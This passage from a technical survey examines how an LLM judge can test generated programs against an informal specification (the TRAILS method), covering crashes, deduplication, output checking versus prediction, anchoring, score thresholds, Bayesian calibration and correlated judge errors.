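| HumanEval | 40 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 22 | 20 | 29 |

On BigCodeBench, using one trace fixed 29.5% of the failures by these counts (26.7% according to the paper's text), compared with 22.4% for starting afresh. On LiveCodeBench, it fixed slightly fewer than starting afresh (4.9% compared with 6.5%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that contest programs mostly fail because the model misunderstood the problem or chose the wrong algorithm, in which case the trace accurately records a program that takes the wrong approach. On all three benchmarks, using one trace fixed more failures than using several.

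Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, found even less benefit from traces. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 faulty programs from three collections, together with a failing test, and compared the fixes with and without an execution trace. The trace clearly helped in only two of the six combinations of model and collection, both with GPT-4. The share of correct fixes rose from 52.9% to 55.8% in one of these, but fell from 79.1% to 73.7% on a collection of students' programs.

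Trace length may be part of the reason. Failed fixes had longer traces than successful ones in two collections, but shorter traces in the students' programs. Longer traces may also come from harder programs. Stronger evidence is that when GPT-4 shortened the traces first, the share of correct fixes was the highest or second highest of all the methods in every combination.

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to judging. Four models wrote programs for HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, and ten tests for each program. In one condition, a model whose program failed a test was given the input, the expected output and the actual output. In the other, the model was given only the input and the intermediate values, and had to decide whether the program was correct. The table gives the average percentage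 of correct programs across the three benchmarks, before and after one round of revision.

| Model | Before revision | After seeing failed tests | After seeing intermediate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 68.9 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9 | 69.4 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 58.4 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.7 | 58.9 | 63.3 |

The drop in the middle column was largest where the programs were already good. On HumanEval+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 89.0% to 81.1% when it was shown failed tests, but rose to 89.6% when it was shown intermediate values instead. Many of the expected outputs in the tests were wrong, and the models changed correct programs to match them. The advantage of intermediate values may come mostly from leaving out these wrong outputs. The procedure described here leaves them out anyway, and Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of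 showing the actual output on its own.

On this evidence, recording the input and output is enough for most runs. Intermediate values also mean little without the code, which Tambon and Papadakis deliberately keep from the judge. If an output looks doubtful, the tester can rerun a deterministic program on the same input to collect the intermediate values.

### When the program crashes

A crash may come from a bug in the program or from an invalid input. If a test calls `rounded_avg` with a word instead of a number, even the correct version will stop with an error. Sometimes the specification requires an error, for example when a function must reject negative numbers.

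If the program stops with an unhandled error, TRAILS assumes that the program is right and the input is wrong. It gives a model the input and the error message, and the model has at most three attempts to produce an input that works. If they all fail, TRAILS abandons the scenario, and if several scenarios in a row produce no working input, it declares the program incorrect. Tambon and Papadakis accept that this will discard some valid inputs, because they see no easy way to tell whether the input or the program is at fault.

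They also document a program that escaped detection in this way, `minimumOperationsToMakeEqual`. It should find the fewest steps that turn x into y, where a step adds 1, subtracts 1, or divides by 5 or 11 if the division is exact. When x is at most y, the program correctly returns y − x. When x is greater, it tries going both up and down from each number, returns to numbers it has already visited, and keeps calling itself until Python ends the run with an error. TRAILS had listed "x greater than y" as a scenario, but every input in it crashed, so none reached the judge. The judge correctly approved the outputs for the other scenarios, and the faulty program passed. Stopping early did not help because the other scenarios supplied plenty of working inputs.

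The faulty `rounded_avg` largely avoids this problem by luck, because it crashes only when n is exactly one more than m. On (6, 5) it divides by zero, so TRAILS would try to correct the input. An obvious correction is (5, 6), which runs without error but no longer tests the case where n is greater than m. On (7, 5) the program returns `'0b0'`, so the judge has a chance to reject it.

A shorter program with the same missing check would not be so lucky for the user:

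```python
from statistics import mean

def rounded_avg(n, m):
    return bin(round(mean(range(n, m + 1))))
```

When n is greater than m, the range is empty and `mean` raises an error. This version is wrong on exactly the same inputs as the first faulty version, but it crashes on all of them, so TRAILS would discard every input that could expose it.

Blaming the program for every crash would be no better, because some generated inputs are invalid. Chen and colleagues checked the inputs that their four models wrote and found that 94.5% to 97.7% were valid on HumanEval and 90.8% to 95.8% on MBPP. If each input independently has a 95% chance of being valid, a set of nine contains at least one invalid input 37% of the time, and a set of 50 does so 92% of the time. If invalid inputs always caused crashes, a tester who rejected every program that crashed would reject correct programs at the same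 rates. Jiang and colleagues' study included a rule that discarded every program that crashed, and it did badly for this reason.

Whether a crash is due to the input or the program also depends on the input format. On contest programs that read typed input, Tambon and Papadakis found that most repairs fixed real mistakes in the input, such as the wrong number of values. A crash is therefore weaker evidence against such a program than against a function that takes two integers.

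### Checking inputs against the specification

A tester can judge an input more fairly by whether the specification allows it, regardless of what the program does with it. For `rounded_avg`, n and m must be positive integers. The pair (6, 5) meets this requirement, so the division error counts against the program. The tester can drop a pair like (0, 5), which doesn't meet it, before running the program.

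But a model has to write this check, or *precondition*, from the same informal description, and can make it too strict or too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives an example of each for a function that searches a sorted list. One precondition required each number to be strictly greater than the last, so it rejected valid lists with repeated numbers. Another checked only the length, so it accepted unsorted lists.

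A precondition that is too loose is hard to notice because, as *AuXSpec* (2026) points out, it looks correct when tried only on valid inputs. If n must lie between 1 and 8, only an input such as n = 9 exposes a check that omits the upper limit. A precondition that is too strict is more dangerous here, because it removes valid inputs from testing and, as *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes, can hide the program's behaviour on them. Given "average the integers from n through m", a model might write a precondition that n can't exceed m. That would exclude both (6, 5) and (7, 5), although the rule about returning -1 shows that the specification allows them.

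Researchers normally test such checks on trusted data. In *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025), a model writes a validation script for each problem, and the script must accept every input in the problem's official tests. A second filter runs many correct solutions on each generated input and discards the input if more than 5% of the results are inconsistent. Someone who has only one candidate program and a description doesn't have official tests or correct solutions to use.

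Another option is to record the exception and pass it to the judge. The judge would first decide whether the specification allows the input, and then whether it allows an error on that input. For (6, 5), it would see that the program stopped with a division error where the specification calls for -1. The judge could still misread the specification, but it would have the error as evidence. TRAILS does not do this, so its results don't measure how well it would work.

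If the tester has other programs for the same task and one of them handles (6, 5) normally, the input is probably valid. If they all crash, He and colleagues treat the input as uninformative. Even with a single program, the harness should keep a list of the discarded inputs and their errors. For `minimumOperationsToMakeEqual`, such a list would show that the program had crashed on every input with x greater than y.

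### Removing duplicate inputs

Two inputs may test the same thing, and each one requires a call to the judge. Within each scenario, TRAILS therefore removes inputs that execute the same lines of code as another input.

The rule compares inputs only within a scenario, so (1, 5) cannot displace (7, 5). It can still remove useful inputs, because two inputs can execute the same lines by different paths. Tambon and Papadakis acknowledge this and suggest also considering the size of the input or how data moves through the program.

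In `rounded_avg`, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) execute the same lines, so TRAILS would keep only one of them. If it kept (1, 2), the tester could no longer tell which rounding convention the program follows.

The rule also leaves very few inputs for simple programs. In the faulty `rounded_avg`, each scenario based on the order or the average of the two numbers keeps only one input, because the program executes the same lines for every pair in the scenario that doesn't crash it. With three scenarios, the judge would see three outputs instead of nine, and one wrong verdict would change the agreement score by a third.

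## Judging each output against the specification

Once the harness has saved the inputs and outputs, a language model can judge them in two ways. In *prediction*, the model works out the correct output from the specification and the input, and a short script compares its answer with the program's output. In *checking*, the model is also given the program's output and judges whether it meets the specification. For the input (7, 13), a predicting model has to produce `'0b1010'` itself, while a checking model is given `'0b1010'` and answers CORRECT or INCORRECT.

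### When checking is easier than solving

Suppose a program must split a number into its prime factors, and it returns 83 and 97 for 8,051. A model can check this output by multiplying the two numbers and quickly confirming that both are prime, but to predict it, the model would have to try one prime after another until it reached 83, the 23rd prime.

Checking saves much less work when the output is a minimum. The function `minimumOperationsToMakeEqual`, described in the previous section, should return 3 for x = 26 and y = 1, because the shortest route is 26, 25, 5, 1. The output is only the number 3, so a judge has to find that route and rule out every shorter one, which amounts to solving the problem. One step from 26 leads to 25 or 27, and two steps lead to 5, 24, 26 or 28, so no shorter route reaches 1. Rejecting an answer that is too high is easier, since a single shorter route disproves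 it.

For `rounded_avg`, confirming a correct output takes about as much work as predicting it, because the judge has to compute the average either way. Rejecting a wrong output can take much less work. On (7, 5), the judge only has to notice that 7 is greater than 5 and that `'0b0'` is not -1.

Checking also works for tasks with several right answers. For example, a function may be allowed to return any two numbers from a list that add up to 10. If a model predicts 4 and 6 but the program returns 3 and 7, a simple comparison would reject a correct output.

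The two designs also make different kinds of mistakes. A wrong prediction always makes a correct output look faulty, but a wrong output is usually still rejected, because it will usually differ from the wrong prediction too. If a model predicts 90% of outputs correctly and its errors are independent, it will wrongly reject at least one of nine outputs from a correct program 61% of the time. A checking model can either reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones.

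*BeSpec* (2026), a method for finding and repairing gaps in specifications, has the model predict properties of the correct output, which is easier than solving the whole problem. The model also links each property to the clause that supports it. In one game task, for instance, every line of output must be exactly YES or NO. For `rounded_avg`, a model could predict that the result is -1 whenever n is greater than m, and otherwise a binary number between n and m. Those properties would expose the missing check but not a rounding mistake.

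### How well models predict outputs

When models write both the input and the expected output of a test, they get the output wrong far more often than the input. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write tests from the descriptions in seven benchmarks and examined each wrong test by hand. On the six benchmarks with complete figures, 80% to 91% of the wrong tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a wrong input.

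Those percentages cover only the wrong tests. To find out how often predictions fail overall, the same researchers gave several models 20 fixed inputs per task and asked for the outputs. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's outputs on programming-contest problems with those of accepted programs, counting only inputs on which all the available accepted programs finished and agreed. The table shows some of the results. Its contest figures cover the 114 problems that Liang and colleagues reserved for evaluation.

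| Model | Tasks | Correct outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | HumanEval | 27.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | HumanEval | 45.64 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | HumanEval | 72.35 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | HumanEval-Pro, a harder version | 52.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Contest problems | 27.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Contest problems | 50.12 |

The two Qwen models did better, at 44.16% and 58.90%, on 142 other problems that Liang and colleagues had used while developing their method. Both models had also seen up to three examples from the problem statement, which a tester with only a description would lack.

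A few wrong predictions can make a whole set of tests unreliable. GPT-4.1-nano predicted 72.35% of individual HumanEval outputs correctly, but it predicted every output correctly for only 16.46% of tasks. If one mismatch were enough to reject a program, this model would reject a correct program on more than four tasks in five.

*Nexus* improves the predictions by having the model discuss them in four roles, write its own version of the program, and check the predictions by running it. With GPT-4.1-mini, 57.73% of the predicted outputs on LiveCodeBench were correct, compared with 46.30% for the best earlier method. Part of that accuracy comes from running a second program rather than from prediction.

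Models did better on real software in a small study. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) took ten bugs from a Java library and described the correct behaviour for each in everyday language. Five models then wrote Java code to compute the expected results from the descriptions. These results matched the researchers' own reference on 88.9% of test cases for DeepSeek-V3, 87.0% for Llama-3-70B, 83.8% for Qwen3-Coder-480B, 70.6% for Gemma-3n and 66.2% for Mistral-7B. Although the models could leave the arithmetic to the code, they all did badly on a bug that required counting decimal digits in several steps.

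Most of these models are small, and the larger ones date from 2024 and 2025. Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for frontier models. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) has the closest result. It gave models from four families a program and an input, and asked them to predict the output without tools. The best setting was right on 93.0% of shorter runs and 77.0% of longer ones. Turning on reasoning raised accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points.

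That test measures how well a model simulates code, not how well it understands a specification, but both tasks require doing long calculations without mistakes. A frontier model with reasoning would probably do much better than the models in the table, but the drop on longer runs suggests that it would still make errors on long calculations.

### How TRAILS reaches a verdict

Tambon and Papadakis designed TRAILS to check outputs rather than predict them because earlier studies had shown that models struggle to write correct expected outputs, especially for complex data types. They did not test prediction as an alternative, so their results don't show how much checking helps.

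For each input, TRAILS converts the program's output to text and gives the judge the specification, the input and the output, but not the code. The judge assesses each output separately. It reasons step by step, explains its decision and answers CORRECT or INCORRECT.

The judges were three open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card: Qwen3-Coder-30B, Devstral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The researchers did not use reasoning modes. They left some randomness in the answers, so a judge could give different verdicts on the same output, but they expect several inputs per scenario to offset this.

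The researchers' main example is a program that must name the winner of a coin game between Alice and Bob. For a = 2 and b = 1, the program returns "Bob", but under the specification Alice goes first and should win. The researchers first gave a model the specification and the code and asked whether the program was correct. The model tried this input, followed the code to "Bob" and approved the program. The TRAILS judge was given the specification, the input and the output "Bob", but not the code. It worked through the rules of the game and rejected the output.

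Reading the code can also lead a model to reject a correct program. One program in the study counts the letter changes needed so that no two neighbouring letters are equal or adjacent in the alphabet. For "abc" it correctly returns 1, but a model reading the code overlooked the line that stops the loop early and arrived at 2. A judge that receives the actual output, 1, can't make this mistake.

### Why the judge should not see the code

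A model that reads a program can easily mistake what the code does for what it should do. *claimcheck* (2026) describes the same problem in formal verification, where a tool proves that a program satisfies a precise specification but not that the specification matches what the user wants. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. A model that reads the user's request before the specification tends to read the missing requirement into the specification and approve it.

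A model told to be careful may not follow the instruction. *claimcheck* instead has one model translate the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original request. Hiding the code from a judge works for the same reason, since a model can't be influenced by something it never received.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, measured how faulty code influences models' judgements. They showed four models a Java method and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion about the expected result was correct. For some questions, they introduced a fault into the method. The table shows how often the models accepted correct assertions when the prompt also included the documentation and the rest of the class.

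| Model | With correct code (%) | With faulty code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.17 | 39.02 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.31 | 37.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.33 | 46.58 |
| Codestral | 80.55 | 72.02 |

The assertions were equally correct in both columns, so the code caused the drop of 7 to 16 points. The experiment provides less evidence about the more dangerous mistake of accepting a wrong output because the code produces it. The wrong assertions came from failed attempts to write tests for the correct code, so most of them probably did not match the faulty code's behaviour either. All four models rejected wrong assertions more often when the code was faulty, whichever prompt they received.

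In a study by Konstantinou and colleagues, models wrote correct assertions more often than they correctly judged assertions written by others, by up to 13.29 points on average. This seems to count against checking, but a model writing an assertion had two advantages that a model predicting an output lacks. It could pick an easy assertion, and in that part of the study it always saw correct code that it could copy from.

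Models also predict outputs less accurately when they are shown faulty code. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 models write tests for HumanEval tasks. When the models saw the task description with correct code, 80.4% of their tests were right, compared with 57.1% when they saw the description with incorrect code. In real projects, tests written from correct code caught 13.5% of bugs, and tests written from incorrect code caught 7.1%.

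The problem persists with a newer model. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis inserted faults into 145 past changes to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

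This setup strongly favoured agreement with the code, because the model had no separate specification and revised each test until it passed on the faulty program or the model ran out of attempts. A judge with a clear specification should do better, but the study shows that a model can end up agreeing with faulty code when that code is its main source of information.

In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) seem to have found the opposite, but showing models the faulty code mainly helped them write valid Java, which a judge that answers CORRECT or INCORRECT doesn't need to do. The study had GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder complete tests for 36 real Java bugs. When the models were shown the whole faulty class, the share of tests that compiled rose from 49.36% to 76.26%, and the share that distinguished the faulty version from the fixed one rose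 from 40.74% to 53.64%. Among tests that compiled, however, the share that distinguished the two versions fell from about 83% to 70%.

### A security judge that sees only traces

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that uses a similar judge to look for security holes. One model writes scripts that attack a program, without stating what should happen. FALCON runs the scripts and records the results. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a model judges the rest from the task description and the execution trace alone.

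The researchers also tested the judging model without the fixed rules, once on traces and once on source code. The table shows the share of insecure cases the model missed and the share of secure cases it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Evidence | Missed (%) | Wrongly flagged (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Trace | 0.18 | 23.92 | 87.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | Code | 28.05 | 50.43 | 61.16 |
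| GPT-5-mini | Trace | 23.46 | 19.86 | 78.31 |
| GPT-5-mini | Code | 29.92 | 51.01 | 60.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Trace | 29.03 | 3.51 | 83.19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Code | 26.92 | 37.31 | 67.23 |

All three models were more accurate with traces, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They still made very different mistakes. GPT-5.2 missed almost no insecure runs but flagged nearly a quarter of the secure ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged few secure runs but missed many insecure ones. No judge saw both the trace and the code, so the experiment shows that traces are better evidence than code, but not that adding the code to a trace makes judges less accurate.

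Le and colleagues also came close to comparing output prediction with output checking. GPT-5.4-mini revised its programs over five rounds. With feedback from FALCON, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 61.34% to 86.55%. When the feedback came instead from tests with expected outputs, written by the attacking model, the share fell by 1.7 points, although more programs passed those tests. This result favours observing what a program does over predicting its output, but it doesn't show how much the model's verdicts contributed, because FALCON's fixed rules were 97.54% accurate on their own.

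Security is also easier for this kind of judge to assess. A secret file appearing in the output is a violation in almost any program, whereas the right answer for `rounded_avg` depends on the details of its specification.

### Irrelevant cues and anchoring

Details that have nothing to do with correctness can change a model's verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested twelve such cues on models choosing the better of two pieces of code. The cues included a note that 90% of developers preferred one candidate's style and a note that a well-known model had written one of the candidates. The judges were Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and a GPT-based model. Accuracy often rose when a cue favoured the better candidate, and could fall sharply when it favoured the worse one. On test generation, a distracting note about formatting and trivia lowered the GPT-based judge's accuracy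 from 77.46% to 62.51%.

A judge that sees one output at a time has no second candidate to compare it with. Hiding the code keeps its comments and style from influencing the judge, and the tester can also leave out who wrote the program. But the output itself can still contain misleading cues, such as the words "verified result" before a wrong number.

The output could also cause *anchoring*, where seeing a number pulls the judge's own estimate towards it. A judge that would have calculated 10 on its own might accept 11 if it sees that output first. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews several studies that found anchoring in language models.

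*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) measured how earlier scores influence LLM judges. In one condition, the share of answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fell by 22.29 points, and GPT-4.1's fell by 14.40. Two Llama models showed no clear change. Averaged across the models, the effect on scores was weakest for code review, at −0.047, compared with −0.338 for factual questions.

Unlike an earlier score, which is someone's opinion, a program's output is the thing being judged. Nobody appears to have measured whether seeing an output anchors a judge. A researcher could test this by asking a model to predict the outputs for a set of inputs, then showing it wrong outputs for the same inputs in separate conversations. If the model accepted wrong outputs where it had predicted the right ones, anchoring would be a likely cause.

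One possible safeguard is to have the judge write its own answer before it sees the program's. Zhao and colleagues used a prompt of this kind, but the cues still affected their judges. The judge may also stick to its own wrong answer and reject a correct output. In an experiment described in the previous section, models similarly changed correct programs to match wrong expected outputs.

### When the specification leaves the answer open

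On (7, 5), the faulty `rounded_avg` returns `'0b0'`. A careful judge answers INCORRECT because the specification requires -1 when n is greater than m. A careless judge might overlook that rule, average 5, 6 and 7, expect `'0b110'` and also answer INCORRECT. Both verdicts are right, but only the first judge's explanation would help someone fix the program.

On (2, 3), the faulty and correct versions both return `'0b10'`, or 2. The average is 2.5, and the specification doesn't define how to round it. A judge that rounds halves up expects `'0b11'` and answers INCORRECT, even for the correct version.

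Among the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 1 to 100, rounding up and rounding to the nearest even number give different results for 1,250 of the pairs with n below m. If a tester drew nine pairs at random, a judge that always rounded up would wrongly flag the correct program at least once about 70% of the time.

A model that predicts the output can't avoid the problem, because it has to give either 2 or 3. A judge that checks outputs can accept both if it is instructed to reject an output only when it contradicts the specification, but it will then also accept 2 when the user wanted 3.

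Mughal and Bilal warn that a verdict based only on a model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of error. A tester can expose such verdicts by requiring the judge to quote the specification sentence that an output violates. The judge could do this for (7, 5) but not for (2, 3). The tester could also allow a third verdict, such as UNDECIDED. TRAILS allows only two verdicts, and FALCON also forces a choice, although it has the judge state what would have settled a doubtful case.

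It is unclear how much ambiguity affects judges in practice. Ma and Eistv had GPT-5.1 rate the ambiguity of their ten requirements and found no clear link with the accuracy of the models' expected results (correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.03). With only ten bugs, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

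More capable judges won't solve this, because only the user knows the missing rule. A user who sees (2, 3) marked UNDECIDED can add a sentence to the specification about how to round halves, and the judge can then check every output that depends on that rule.

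## Combining the verdicts into one decision

The judge returns a verdict on each output, but the user needs one decision about the whole program. If the judge calls c of k outputs CORRECT, the agreement score is c/k, and the user accepts the program when

c/k ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold. Tambon and Papadakis use this rule in TRAILS and report results for thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The highest of these worked best overall, with 0.7 close behind. They chose it after seeing the results on their own two datasets, so it may suit other programs less well.

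With so few inputs, a threshold simply sets how many INCORRECT verdicts, or *flags*, the user will tolerate:

| Threshold | Nine inputs | Four inputs | Three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 flags | 1 flag | 1 flag |
| 0.7 | 2 flags | 1 flag | none |
| 0.8 | 1 flag | none | none |

### What a single flag proves

One wrong output on a valid input proves that a program is faulty, but a flag may be the judge's mistake.

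Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, and its mistakes are independent. A correct program gets through nine inputs without a flag with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%, so rejecting on any flag would reject 37% of correct programs. Another 30% get exactly one flag, so tolerating one flag reduces the false rejections to about 7%.

A real judge may be much worse. In the security experiment in the previous section, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 24% of secure cases. At that rate, a user who tolerated one flag among nine verdicts would still reject about two thirds of correct programs.

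Tolerating some failures also means accepting some faulty programs. If a fault affects one input of nine and the judge catches it, the score is 8/9, or 0.89, which passes all three thresholds. At a threshold of 0.8, the user would reject this program only if the judge also wrongly flagged at least one of the eight correct outputs. With a 5% error rate, that happens 34% of the time.

Making the flags more reliable avoids this trade-off. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 15 faulty and 17 correct versions of Python library functions. Tests generated from a prompt that asked for edge cases caught 83% of the faulty programs but rejected 68% of the correct ones. Tests based on the library's documented rules caught every faulty program and rejected no correct ones. However, those rules supplied details missing from the task descriptions,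 and a user with only an incomplete description doesn't have them.

### How grouping changes the decision

Suppose a tester runs the faulty `rounded_avg` on nine inputs:

- n below m: (1, 5), (2, 6), (7, 13) and (10, 20);
- n equal to m: (1, 1), (4, 4), (9, 9) and (50, 50);
- n above m: (7, 5).

A judge that makes no mistakes flags only (7, 5). The score is 8/9 and the user accepts the faulty program.

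Now suppose the tester first removes duplicates as TRAILS does, keeping only one input when several in the same scenario execute the same lines. One input remains in each of the three scenarios, so the score is 2/3 and the user rejects the program at a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8.

The tester could also have grouped the same inputs by their larger number: up to 5, 6 to 9, and 10 or more. The middle group contains (2, 6), (9, 9) and (7, 5). The tester would keep two of these, because (7, 5) skips the line inside the loop and the other two don't. Four inputs would remain in total, and the score would be 3/4.

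| Inputs that count | Score | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 8/9 | accept | accept | accept |
| After grouping by order | 2/3 | accept | reject | reject |
| After grouping by size | 3/4 | accept | accept | reject |

The rows differ only in how many ordinary inputs count alongside the input (7, 5). The program and the verdict on each output stay the same.

Scoring each scenario separately removes much of this effect. The user could reject a program if the judge flags most of the outputs in any one scenario. In the example, the judge flags the only output with n above m, so the user would reject the program no matter how many ordinary inputs it handles correctly.

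This rule can also reduce false rejects. With three scenarios of three inputs each and the same 5% error rate, a correct program gets two or more flags in the same scenario only 2% of the time, compared with 7% for two or more flags across all nine inputs. But if each scenario has only one input, a single mistaken flag rejects the program, and false rejects rise to 14%. The rule can also miss a fault that affects only one input in a scenario of three.

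### From a score to a probability

The agreement score is the share of tested outputs that the judge approved. In the example above, it is 8/9 although the program is certainly wrong. Tambon and Papadakis describe the score as an approximation of the probability that the program is correct, but that probability also depends on how often the judge makes mistakes, how often the tests trigger faults, and how often the model writes correct programs.

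Bayes' rule combines these quantities. Let b be the probability that the program is correct before the judge has seen any output. Let a be the probability that the judge flags an output if the program is correct, and f the probability that it flags one if the program is faulty. The program is correct and receives a flag with probability ba. It is faulty and receives a flag with probability (1 − b)f. Once a flag has arrived, one of these two things must have happened, so

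P(correct | INCORRECT) = ba / (ba + (1 − b)f).

For a CORRECT verdict, a and f become 1 − a and 1 − f. The arithmetic is easier with odds, b/(1 − b). A flag multiplies the odds of correctness by a/f, and a CORRECT verdict multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − f). *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same rule for a checker that accepts or rejects answers. If the judge never flags a correct output, a is zero, so one flag reduces the probability of correctness to zero.

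If a is still 5%, a faulty program gives wrong outputs on a third of the tested inputs, and the judge flags 90% of those outputs, then f = (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.05) = 1/3. Each flag multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 0.15, and each CORRECT verdict multiplies them by 1.425.

The starting probability varies widely between tasks. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a correct program on its first attempt 79% of the time on MBPP+, but only 17% on medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems. The table uses round numbers close to these and treats the nine verdicts as independent.

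| Flags | Score | Probability correct, starting from 80% | Probability correct, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/9 | 99% | 86% |
| 1 | 8/9 | 91% | 39% |
| 2 | 7/9 | 52% | 6% |
| 3 | 6/9 | 10% | 1% |

A score of 8/9 can therefore mean that a program is probably right or probably wrong, depending on the difficulty of the task.

This calculation would still give the faulty `rounded_avg` a 91% chance of being correct, because it treats all inputs alike. Most faulty programs handle (1, 5) correctly, so a CORRECT verdict there should barely change the odds. To account for this, the tester would need a separate f for each kind of input.

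### Measuring the error rates

A tester can estimate a and f from a *calibration set*, a collection of programs already known to be right or wrong. Papamarkou and colleagues estimate the probability that a checker passes a correct program as

(correct programs passed + 1) / (correct programs checked + 2),

and do the same for faulty programs. The added numbers keep a small sample from giving a rate of exactly 0 or 1, which would allow one verdict to settle the matter.

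A checker's pass rates on one kind of task may not apply to another. One checker in the study was an LLM that read the problem and the code. On repaired programs from HumanEvalFix, its pass rate was at least 70 percentage points higher for correct programs than for faulty ones. On Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to medium LiveCodeBench problems, it passed faulty programs slightly more often than correct ones. Counting its approval as evidence of correctness on those problems would have made the decision worse.

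Weighting the evidence by measured error rates improved the ranking of faulty programs overall. Papamarkou and colleagues' weighted probabilities scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.795 for the plain share of successful checks (higher is better). The plain share was slightly better on medium problems but much worse on hard ones. The evidence included tests supplied with the problems, which a user with only a specification would not have.

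Tambon and Papadakis also suggest using a calibration set to choose the threshold directly. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that it will either keep the risk of failure on accepted tasks below a set limit or decline to answer. Its calibration set consists of tasks with trusted tests. A user without such tests would have to borrow tasks from a benchmark and hope that they resemble the new task.

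Calibration cannot add information that the original score lacks. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) converted models' uncertainty scores into probabilities of correctness. On MBPP+, calibration substantially reduced the errors in these probabilities, but they were hardly better than assigning every program the benchmark's average success rate. Such probabilities can be accurate on average but help little in deciding which program to accept.

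### Asking the judge again

A cheaper remedy is to ask the judge again about each flagged output and reject the program only if the second verdict agrees. If the two verdicts were independent, a 5% error rate would fall to 0.25% per output, and the user would reject about 2% of correct programs after nine inputs. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) assumes independence on the grounds that each question goes to the judge in a new conversation.

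A new conversation doesn't remove the cause of a repeated mistake. If the judge believes that halves always round up, it will reject 2 as the answer for (2, 3) every time. Let p be the judge's error rate and ρ the correlation between its errors on the same question. After one mistake, the probability of a second is

p + ρ(1 − p).

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this correlation on a benchmark where models choose the better of two answers. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. With p at 5% and ρ at 0.7, the second verdict repeats a mistake 71.5% of the time, and the user still rejects 28% of correct programs. With ρ at 0.95, the user rejects 36% of them, almost as many as without the second question.

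More votes bring little improvement. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.3 independent votes, and no number of repeats is worth more than 1.43.

Asking the judge the same question several times helps with random slips, such as a miscalculated average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three votes, and reaching 95% took eleven. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority of three runs agreed with human ratings more often than a single run did on average. But the majority can still be wrong, and reliably will be if the judge misreads a rule.

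The same misreading can also affect several inputs at once. If a tester's nine inputs include (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7), a judge that rounds halves up flags all three outputs of the correct `rounded_avg`. The score is 6/9, and the user rejects the program at a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8. The earlier estimate of 7% false rejects assumed independent mistakes, so it doesn't cover this case. Scoring by scenario doesn't help, because all three inputs belong to the scenario with halves.

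### Bringing in another judge

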